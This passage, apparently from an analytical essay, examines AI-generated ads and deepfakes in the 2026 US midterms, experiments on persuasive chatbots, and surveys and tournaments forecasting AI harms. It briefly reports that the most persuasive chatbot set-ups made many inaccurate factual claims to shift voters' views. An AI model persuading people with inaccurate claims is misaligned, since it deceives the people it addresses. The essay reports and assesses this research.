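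Even so, the $137 million spent on identified AI ads was only about 2 percent of all political advertising for the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project.

### Who used AI, and for what

The Wesleyan tally includes any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI, whether or not it was deceptive. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) described a video-game-themed attack on Democratic candidates in Michigan, which nobody could mistake for real footage. In Maine, an ad showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Researchers would need to sort the 220 ads, as Kapoor and Narayanan sorted their 78, to determine how many were meant to deceive.

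Ads against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, came closer to what people had feared. Citizens for Sanity released six of them. In one, PolitiFact reported, a lifelike Talarico seems to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries children past him. Days later, the Senate Republicans' official account posted a video of an AI Talarico reading out posts that the real Talarico had written years before, though he had never made the speech. The video's "AI-generated" label was in small type that was easy to miss, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

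Etzioni had noted in October that the ads came from American campaigns, not foreign operatives. These campaigns can already pay to distribute their ads, so the distribution bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan described does not stop them. Republican operatives told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make, which may matter a good deal to a campaign that wants twenty versions of an ad.

The midterms also tested whether safeguards had prevented harm in 2024. By 2026 Meta and X had dropped their professional fact-checkers in favour of notes written by users, and there was still no federal rule on AI in campaign messages. More states had laws, at least 29 according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), but nearly three-quarters of the ads in the October tally had no disclaimer. There was much more AI content in 2026 than in 2024, as one would expect if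 platform policies had been holding it back. But the tools had also improved, and more campaign consultants were using them. In a trade survey that Greenwood cites, 83 percent of political professionals used AI at least weekly, up from 59 percent a year earlier. With only one election before these changes and one after, the effect of weaker platform policies can't be separated from the effect of better and more widely used tools.

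### Did the ads sway voters?

After the vote, Javaid's November report ran under the headline that AI-generated ads "didn't sway voters". To support this strong causal claim, a study would have to compare people who saw the ads with similar people who did not, using a sample large enough to detect a small difference.

The evidence published during the campaign was about attitudes toward AI ads. In a poll of likely voters that Greenwood reported, 95 percent said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. Operatives quoted by Axios expected a backlash from voters who dismissed AI ads as "slop" or thought their makers dishonest. This evidence suggests that AI ads are unpopular, but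 campaigns still run negative ads even though voters have told pollsters for decades that they dislike them. In late October Dale Leal still described the electoral impact as "yet to be seen".

Comparing election results does not help much either. Republican sponsors bought about four-fifths of the ads, so comparing races with and without them partly reflects how Republicans did in different places. Campaigns may also buy more ads where they are already struggling.

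The best reason to think that the AI ads changed few votes comes from research on ordinary campaign ads. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 US campaign and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2020. In each experiment, some people saw a campaign ad and others saw an unrelated one. On average, a campaign ad moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero, and the effect varied little by type of ad or viewer. Forecasters should have expected AI ads to have similarly small effects.

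An effect of 0.7 points is also very hard to detect. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.7-point shift in a roughly even race, a researcher would need about 80,000 people in each group. So the evidence supports the claim that nobody has shown an effect and that any effect was probably small. A small effect would not matter in most races but could decide one with a margin of a few hundred votes.

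AI fakes could also cause harm that would not show up in election results. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said his bigger worry was the liar's dividend. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that people may keep a bad feeling about a politician after seeing a fake, even if they know it is fake. If she is right, disclaimers protect viewers less than their supporters hope.

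### Chatbots that argue

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from experiments in which people talk to an AI about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted ratings by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had started out opposed. Conversations were roughly 40 to 50 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

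A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of the conversations with one of the models remained, a fairly durable change from a single chat. Supplying many factual claims, true or not, worked best, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have expected. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30 percent of the checkable claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

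In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with AI could change voters' views of candidates. In the US part of the study, before the 2024 vote, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, before their 2025 elections, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. The US effects may have been smaller because Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

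These effects are large for political science, and both studies have a strong design because the researchers assigned people at random. The sceptics' claim that it is extremely hard to persuade people who disagree no longer holds in general, but their argument about distribution still does. Participants in an experiment are paid to stay in the conversation. A campaign would have to find undecided voters or opponents willing to argue with a chatbot for several minutes, and then hope they remember the conversation on election day, after they have also talked to the other side's chatbot.

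An invented example shows how much depends on how many voters chatbots reach. Suppose a state has a million voters and, generously, that a 4-point shift in attitude means 4 percent of those who talk to a chatbot change their vote. Suppose also that 40 percent of that effect lasts until election day.

| Share of voters who talk to the chatbot | Votes changed at once | Votes changed a month later | Change in the margin |
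|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 160 | 320 votes, or 0.03 points |
| 10% | 4,000 | 1,600 | 3,200 votes, or 0.3 points |
| 30% | 12,000 | 4,800 | 9,600 votes, or about 1 point |

A chatbot that reached 1 percent of voters would change the outcome of only an extremely close race, while one that reached 30 percent would change quite a few. A campaign's own chatbot is unlikely to reach 30 percent. But people already choose to ask general-purpose chatbots about politics, so the companies that build them do not have to find an audience. The risk from these products depends on what the companies train or instruct their models to argue, which a propagandist with a new tool does not control. This differs from the danger most people warned about in 2024, and I know of no way to detect it by counting deepfakes.

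The 2026 deepfake study from Utah Valley University is weaker evidence, though it got a bolder headline. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026), researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative, showed each of them one of four videos (a real and a synthetic one for each side), and asked again. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the real and synthetic videos in how much opinions changed.

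This does not show that the two were equally effective. With about 316 people in each group, if a third of each changed their answers, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the real videos. Because both groups watched a video, the comparison also does not show how much watching one changed people's answers. The researchers had invented the initiative, so participants had no existing opinion of it, and they answered again straight after the video. Voters in a real campaign have party loyalties and weeks to forget a video before they vote.

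The study is more convincing on detection. Almost 60 percent of those who saw a deepfake said it was real, while only half of those who saw a real video did. Most viewers therefore have no reliable way to tell the two apart when labels are missing or in small type. But the persuasion result fits the sceptics' case rather well. If a synthetic speaker persuades people about as well as a real one, AI has made the video cheaper to produce but not more persuasive, and its makers still have to find an audience.

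### Which 2024 predictions failed, and which were early

The warnings for 2024 fall into different groups once the results of both elections are in.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made misinformation would flood the 2024 campaign | About 6 percent of documented false claims in the US involved AI | Failed |
| A fake of a presidential candidate would break just before the November vote | No widely seen case is known, though the robocall preceded a primary by two days | Failed |
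| AI ads would become a regular part of campaigns | Under $50,000 in 2024, then at least $137 million by mid-October 2026 | Early |
| AI-distorted information "could destabilize societies" | The Forum specified no event or threshold | Never testable |
| AI would increase the spread of false information | Even one extra fake would count | True but nearly empty |
| AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse | The counts support this for 2024, and nobody has tested persuasive chatbots in a campaign | Right for 2024 |

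The evidence that the first prediction failed is fairly strong. Even if the News Literacy Project missed half of the AI items and none of the others, AI's share would be only about 11 percent. The absence of an election-eve fake is weaker evidence, because it concerns a single event that Farid never said was likely.

The early prediction matters more for judging future warnings. Someone who concluded from the 2024 elections that campaigns had little use for AI would have been badly wrong within two years. If she had given a 10 percent chance that identified spending on AI ads would pass $100 million in the 2026 cycle, her Brier score would be 0.81.

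Still, the evidence from 2026 does not show that the sceptics were wrong. After the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they did not think better technology would eventually make AI disinformation effective. They were writing about whether fakes change minds, while the 2026 tallies measure only how much campaigns spent on them. Showing that the quiet 2024 elections led people to underestimate what came next would require forecasts of AI advertising recorded in 2025, along with the forecasters' reasons.

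## Surveys and tournaments that track forecasts of AI harm

Several research groups have collected numerical forecasts about AI. Some put the same question to experts, skilled forecasters or the public more than once, and others run forecasting tournaments. Press quotations cannot show whether anyone's estimate of AI harm rose and later fell, because few of the people quoted gave a number and reporters seldom asked for a second one. Most of the research groups' questions are about what AI will be able to do or about very large disasters, so the answers reveal little about election fakes. But expert estimates of danger have been much steadier than the commentary, and most of the large errors in scored forecasts came from expecting too little of AI.

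### How much a forecast should move

A cycle of alarm and backlash would move estimates by more than the evidence justifies, but people rarely agree on how much movement is justified. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin 2019, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2021) presents a test that avoids this problem because it needs only the forecaster's own series of probabilities.

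The test compares two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes between successive probabilities. *Uncertainty* for a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent and zero when *p* is 0 or 100 percent. If a forecaster updates rationally, her expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. If the question is eventually settled, uncertainty ends at zero, so her expected total movement equals *p*(1 − *p*) for her first estimate.

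The proof is short. If she says *p* today and *p*′ tomorrow, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out to

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

A rational forecaster cannot expect tomorrow's estimate to be higher or lower on average than today's, because she would already have changed today's. So *p* − *p*′ averages zero, and so does the whole product. The total is positive when high estimates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as they would in a cycle of alarm and backlash.

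Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the chance that two coin tosses both land heads. That chance starts at 25 percent, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, as the rule requires, but in this example a perfectly rational observer's estimate moves more than that half the time and less the other half.

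A hypothetical forecaster might put the probability of an AI harm at 0.2, 0.6, 0.15, 0.5, 0.1 and finally 0, rising after alarming demonstrations, falling after quiet months, and reaching zero when the deadline passes. The squared changes are 0.16, 0.2025, 0.1225, 0.16 and 0.01, and sum to 0.655. The starting uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the forecast moved about four times as much as one would expect.

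That is suspicious but does not prove she overreacted. Movement can never be negative, so if it averages 0.16, it can reach 0.655 in as many as 24 percent of cases (0.16 divided by 0.655). She may have received good evidence each time, which happened to point in opposite directions. To reject rationality from one series at the usual 5 percent level, a researcher using Augenblick and Rabin's tighter bound would need movement of about 2.2. Only many series together can distinguish overreaction from bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb for the practical version of the test is a total movement of at least 3, which five series like this one would reach. But the series have to be independent, and five forecasts about the same election are not, because the same news moves them all.

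Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters moved 20 percent more than they should have. Those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so luck alone doesn't explain the excess. Prices in a large sports-betting market showed almost no excess movement. Practised forecasters evidently overreact, but by far less than the fourfold excess in the invented series.

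The test has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it is insensitive to swings in small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of a deadly epidemic goes from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent and back. The estimate has changed fivefold twice, but the movement is only about 0.0003 against a starting uncertainty of 0.003, so she could repeat the swing ten times before exceeding what the rule allows. Second, the test doesn't work on estimates of a date or a sum of money. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a jump from 0.01 to 0.99 is clearly huge. Dates and dollar losses have no such limits, so a revision of 13 years may be large or small.

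In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found experimentally that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, and that betting and financial markets show the same pattern. If this holds for AI, people would read too much into one quiet election and too little into a model that passes a very hard test.

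### Researchers moved their dates but not their fears

The year 2023 was a good natural test of whether news coverage sways experts' forecasts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and two widely signed public letters had warned about AI's dangers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, which repeated many questions from the team's 2022 survey.

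The researchers' estimates of disaster hardly changed. The median probability they gave to future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent in both years, and the mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent. On a version of the question about humans failing to control AI, the median was 10 percent in both years. But on a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, the share of researchers who put at least a 10 percent chance on extremely bad outcomes fell from 48 to 38 percent.

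In 2022, the combined forecast of surveyed researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The extinction question had no deadline, so a researcher could, without contradiction, expect powerful AI sooner but not think it more dangerous.

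The steady 5 percent median in 2022 and 2023 is slightly weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023, and the two groups were mostly different people. Respondents also tend to give round numbers, and a median can stay at 5 percent while quite a few people move from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. Still, if alarm had spread through the field in 2023, the mean and the share above 10 percent should have risen together, and they did not.

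### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better designed to measure change because it returns to the same people. Since June 2025, the institute has regularly questioned more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the panel repeated a question. Panelists estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, first in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Nate Silver devised the scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

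| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's estimates barely changed. All three groups moved in the same direction, so the averages don't look like a swing between alarm and backlash. But they hide larger individual changes. About 15 percent of participants raised their estimate by more than a full level, which is roughly the difference between credit cards and electricity, and 11 percent lowered it by as much. Two answers from each person are too few to tell whether those people overreacted. The scale also measures the size of an effect, not whether it is good or bad, so a higher estimate is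 not a forecast of harm.

The panel forecast harm a month later, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Assuming such an event would happen, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 15 percent chance of such an event by then.

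Experts also estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe separately for a world in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. A catastrophe is defined as an AI-related event or series of events that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
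|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The cybercrime forecasts are more restrained than they sound, because the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, however fast AI progresses. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 percent a year. The median forecasts imply growth of about 22 percent a year to 2031 if AI progress is rapid and about 14 percent if it is slow. But the experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid, and $93 billion would continue the recent trend almost exactly.

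The institute reported no revisions to these harm forecasts because it had no earlier answers to compare them with. Showing whether estimates of harm have swung will require asking the questions again at least once, and the catastrophe estimates are so low that the movement test would miss a swing in them. Scorers will also have to discard any conditional forecasts that assumed the wrong pace of progress.

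### Wording can matter more than news

Anyone comparing two surveys has to check that they asked the same question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a 50 percent chance of happening, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the estimated 50 percent date was 17 years away among those who gave years and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made the date about 70 years later, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Both gaps are larger than the 13-year revision that made news.

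The extinction questions have a similar problem. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them together. But researchers asked about losing control gave a median estimate of 10 percent, while those asked the broader question gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

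The choice of respondents can matter just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer of about 50 percent to a close copy of the 5 percent question before the event began. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are not typical, and the organisers had slightly changed the question's wording and replaced free-form answers with ranges. A reader who overlooked these differences could report that fear of extinction had risen tenfold in two years.

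Two expert groups asked within months of each other can appear to disagree widely. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing much changed. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 15 percent by 2031 for a harm that needed only 50 deaths to count. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because the MIT study counted "civilization-scale intangible harms" such as the collapse of democratic norms. The risks also overlap, so treating them as independent exaggerates the total. Rating 24 risks one at a time probably also leads people to give each a sizable probability, whereas a single question about any AI-driven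 disaster makes them settle on one total.

The institute misreported one of LEAP's questions. Its first report on the panel originally said that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. After another forum user complained, the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that nobody had been asked for that probability. Panelists had estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous five years.

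The probability of rapid progress and the expected share of the panel that will say "rapid" can be quite different. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely, and expects 85 percent of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 percent. Someone certain that progress would be slow could still answer 20. Titotal thinks many respondents misread the question, which was more than three pages long, and one superforecaster admitted that he had. So nobody can convert the reported 23 percent back into a probability.

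The institute corrected the wording. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind the panel, told titotal that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. He defended the indirect question because it can be scored in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Asking for both numbers, as titotal suggested, would have kept that advantage. Another forum user objected that even the slow scenario included robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, so a firm sceptic had no option that matched his view.

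Resolution rules can also determine whether an event counts toward a forecast. In June 2026 the median LEAP expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. Someone who remembered only the gist of the forecast might have thought the restriction it described had already happened.

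### What the public says

Polls of the general public usually measure how concerned people are, not how likely they think harm is. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in late 2021, 38 percent in December 2022, and 52 percent in August 2023.

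Concern then held steady, at 51 percent in August 2024 and 50 percent in June 2025, a change well within sampling error. The November 2024 election fell between the two surveys, and the predicted flood of AI misinformation never came. If people dismiss warnings when the predicted harm doesn't happen, concern should have dropped. This is reasonably good evidence against a large general backlash. But the question is broad enough to cover jobs, privacy and homework, so people could have stopped worrying about deepfakes in elections without changing their answer.

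Bentley University and Gallup asked a different question and found that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, but only 31 percent did in 2024 and 2025. A critic could cite this result as proof that alarm had faded, or the Pew series as proof that it had not. Most of the Bentley–Gallup fall came before the 2024 election, so the uneventful election cannot explain most of it.

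In spring 2026, 42 percent of LEAP's public sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. Yet the public put the odds of a major AI-driven disaster at 35 percent, compared with the experts' 62 percent. Raising public concern about AI therefore does not necessarily raise people's estimates of a specific harm.

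Norden and Harris's warning about the midterms was one of several that gained attention in September 2026. The Pew readings up to June 2025 and LEAP's answers up to early July 2026 predate these warnings. A yearly poll couldn't isolate the public's reaction anyway, because the warnings, a new product or layoffs could each raise concern between one summer and the next. To measure the reaction, pollsters would have to ask the same question just before the warnings, just after them, and again some months later to see whether concern had fallen back.

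### What happened when the forecasts came due

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters gave probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another, but the two groups' views of long-run risk stayed far apart. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3 percent among AI experts and about 0.4 percent among superforecasters.

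By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
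| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These numbers need interpreting because the institute could choose which level of progress to ask about only after seeing what AI had achieved. A well-calibrated forecaster who states in advance how likely each level is will, over many questions, give an average probability of about 50 percent to progress at least as great as what occurred. The superforecasters' average was about 10 percent. If the four results were unrelated, a well-calibrated group would do this badly about once in a thousand tries. But all four depend on how fast AI improved, so they are closely related, and if they amount to a single result, the chance is more like one in ten. The superforecasters' miss was serious, but the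 table's four lines make it look like four separate misses.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain their error about AI.

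Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the institute's comparison group of educated members of the public scored far worse. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow trends that continued, so "no change" was usually right.

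The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' larger error on AI therefore does not show that the experts were right about extinction, and neither group's record on three-year questions settles a question about 2100. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

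### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, recorded a missed forecast on a question closer to actual harm. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

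Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The two estimates also imply that the experts thought an early arrival was unlikely. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passes the test can't consistently give AI more than a 20 percent chance of passing it in time (0.3 divided by 1.5), even if she thinks there is no risk otherwise.

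By their own reasoning, the experts should have raised their estimate about fivefold in 2025, but it is hard to tell whether they did. Later that year, a different group of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists estimated the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median was again 0.3 percent. This group may have underreacted to strong evidence, or they may never have thought that a written test of laboratory knowledge justified a fivefold increase.

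The experts were more hopeful about precautions. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but it fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also blocked attempts to get around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If no epidemic comes, these estimates will help in judging how much credit the safeguards should get, because the experts made them in advance.

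### An alarm that forecasters got wrong

That later group of 77 made the clearest recorded error in the other direction. A nonprofit called Active Site had run a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on the kind of laboratory tasks needed to rebuild a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions before anyone in the group knew the result.

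The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 percent (about five people) and 5.2 percent (about four), so AI gave no detectable help. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent. This may be because experts forget how hard a task is for beginners, but with only 17 virologists, the differences between forecaster groups were not statistically significant.

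Parry and colleagues then asked the same people again, which is rarely done after a false alarm. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They cut their predictions for novices much more heavily. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, they expected about 7 percent of the AI group to succeed, and 11 percent by 2030. This was a measured response to a disappointing result, since they made a large revision to what the trial had tested and a small one to the more distant harm. It is the closest these records come to a direct observation of the step between alarm and backlash, and no backlash occurred. But these were people whose judgment others already paid attention to, and they saw the result as a table of numbers, not as a joke about doomsayers.

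Forecasters may even have cut their estimate too far. The trial could not rule out a modest benefit from AI, and it tested models that companies have since replaced. Only a repeat of the trial will show whether 7 percent was too low.

### More misses than alarms

Two more of the panel's forecasts look too low. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, and a reader noted that earlier models had between them already solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, a smaller advance than reaching the 2030 forecast within a month suggests.

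Experts surveyed in the spring of 2026 forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The research group METR, which measures this, reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open and more than seven months of the year remained.

Forecasters in another survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. These respondents were unusual in that half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would end extremely badly. As the tournament showed, their accuracy about one year of progress is little evidence that they are right about the harm.

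Most of the large errors were therefore underestimates of AI capabilities, which forecasters tend to make about test results. The main false alarm was about what a capability would do in unskilled hands, where forecasters expected too much of AI in the one good laboratory trial. Clark found much the same combination of errors when he reviewed the GPT-2 warning. None of these questions has yet resolved with a large AI-caused harm, so nobody has scored a forecast of one that arrived early.

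The records also give little support to the idea that earlier false alarms caused the misses. The tournament's participants gave their low estimates in 2022, so the quiet elections of 2024 could not have influenced them, and mockery of the GPT-2 warning probably did not lead superforecasters to misjudge a mathematics test. A simpler explanation is that they assumed the near future would look like the recent past, which worked well for most of the other questions but poorly for AI.

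## Why public warnings and public dismissals both overshoot

The forecasters in the surveys and tournaments changed their estimates of harm very little, and most of their large errors came from underestimating AI. Public commentary swings much more, possibly because the people quoted are not the forecasters whose estimates are recorded. Other possible reasons are how people react to new technology and what they stand to gain from sounding an alarm or mocking one. Most researchers have focused on explaining the warnings, but several of their explanations apply equally well to the dismissals.

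### The Sisyphean cycle

In 1941 Mary Preston, an American pediatrician, reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics. Many parents would now be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Preston and argues that the same fear returns with each new technology, in four stages:

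1. **Panic creation.** People see a new technology taking up more of children's time and connect it to something that already worries them, such as teenage violence.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by looking concerned, but they leave scientists to find the answer.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists study the technology without a theory to build on, so they repeat questions that earlier researchers asked about older technologies.
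4. **No progress, new panic.** The evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, a newer technology appears, and everyone's attention moves to it.

Orben, a psychologist, named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. Researchers usually begin by asking whether a technology harms children in general. Then they ask which children and which content, and eventually whether troubled children simply use it more. By then they have useful findings about an older technology, such as television or comic books. When smartphones arrive, the next group starts again by asking whether smartphones harm children in general. Orben thinks more of the findings could carry over if researchers studied what a technology lets people do. For AI, that would mean studying cheap voice imitation, for example, regardless of which company's product people use.

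Her evidence is a series of historical cases, nearly all of them about media that children used in their free time. The pattern might be very different for feared industrial chemicals. AI also fits the first stage badly, because many of the early warnings came from people who build it.

Orben does not claim that the fears were all mistaken, and in her fourth stage the scientists still have no answer. She also draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, it is so entrenched that controlling it is slow and expensive. That is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. More recently, she and her colleague J. Nathan Matias told the University of Cambridge that science cannot keep up with digital technology and should be reformed before AI exposes society to more risk. Her work is therefore poor support for the claim that fears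 about AI are groundless.

### Attention fades whether or not the problem does

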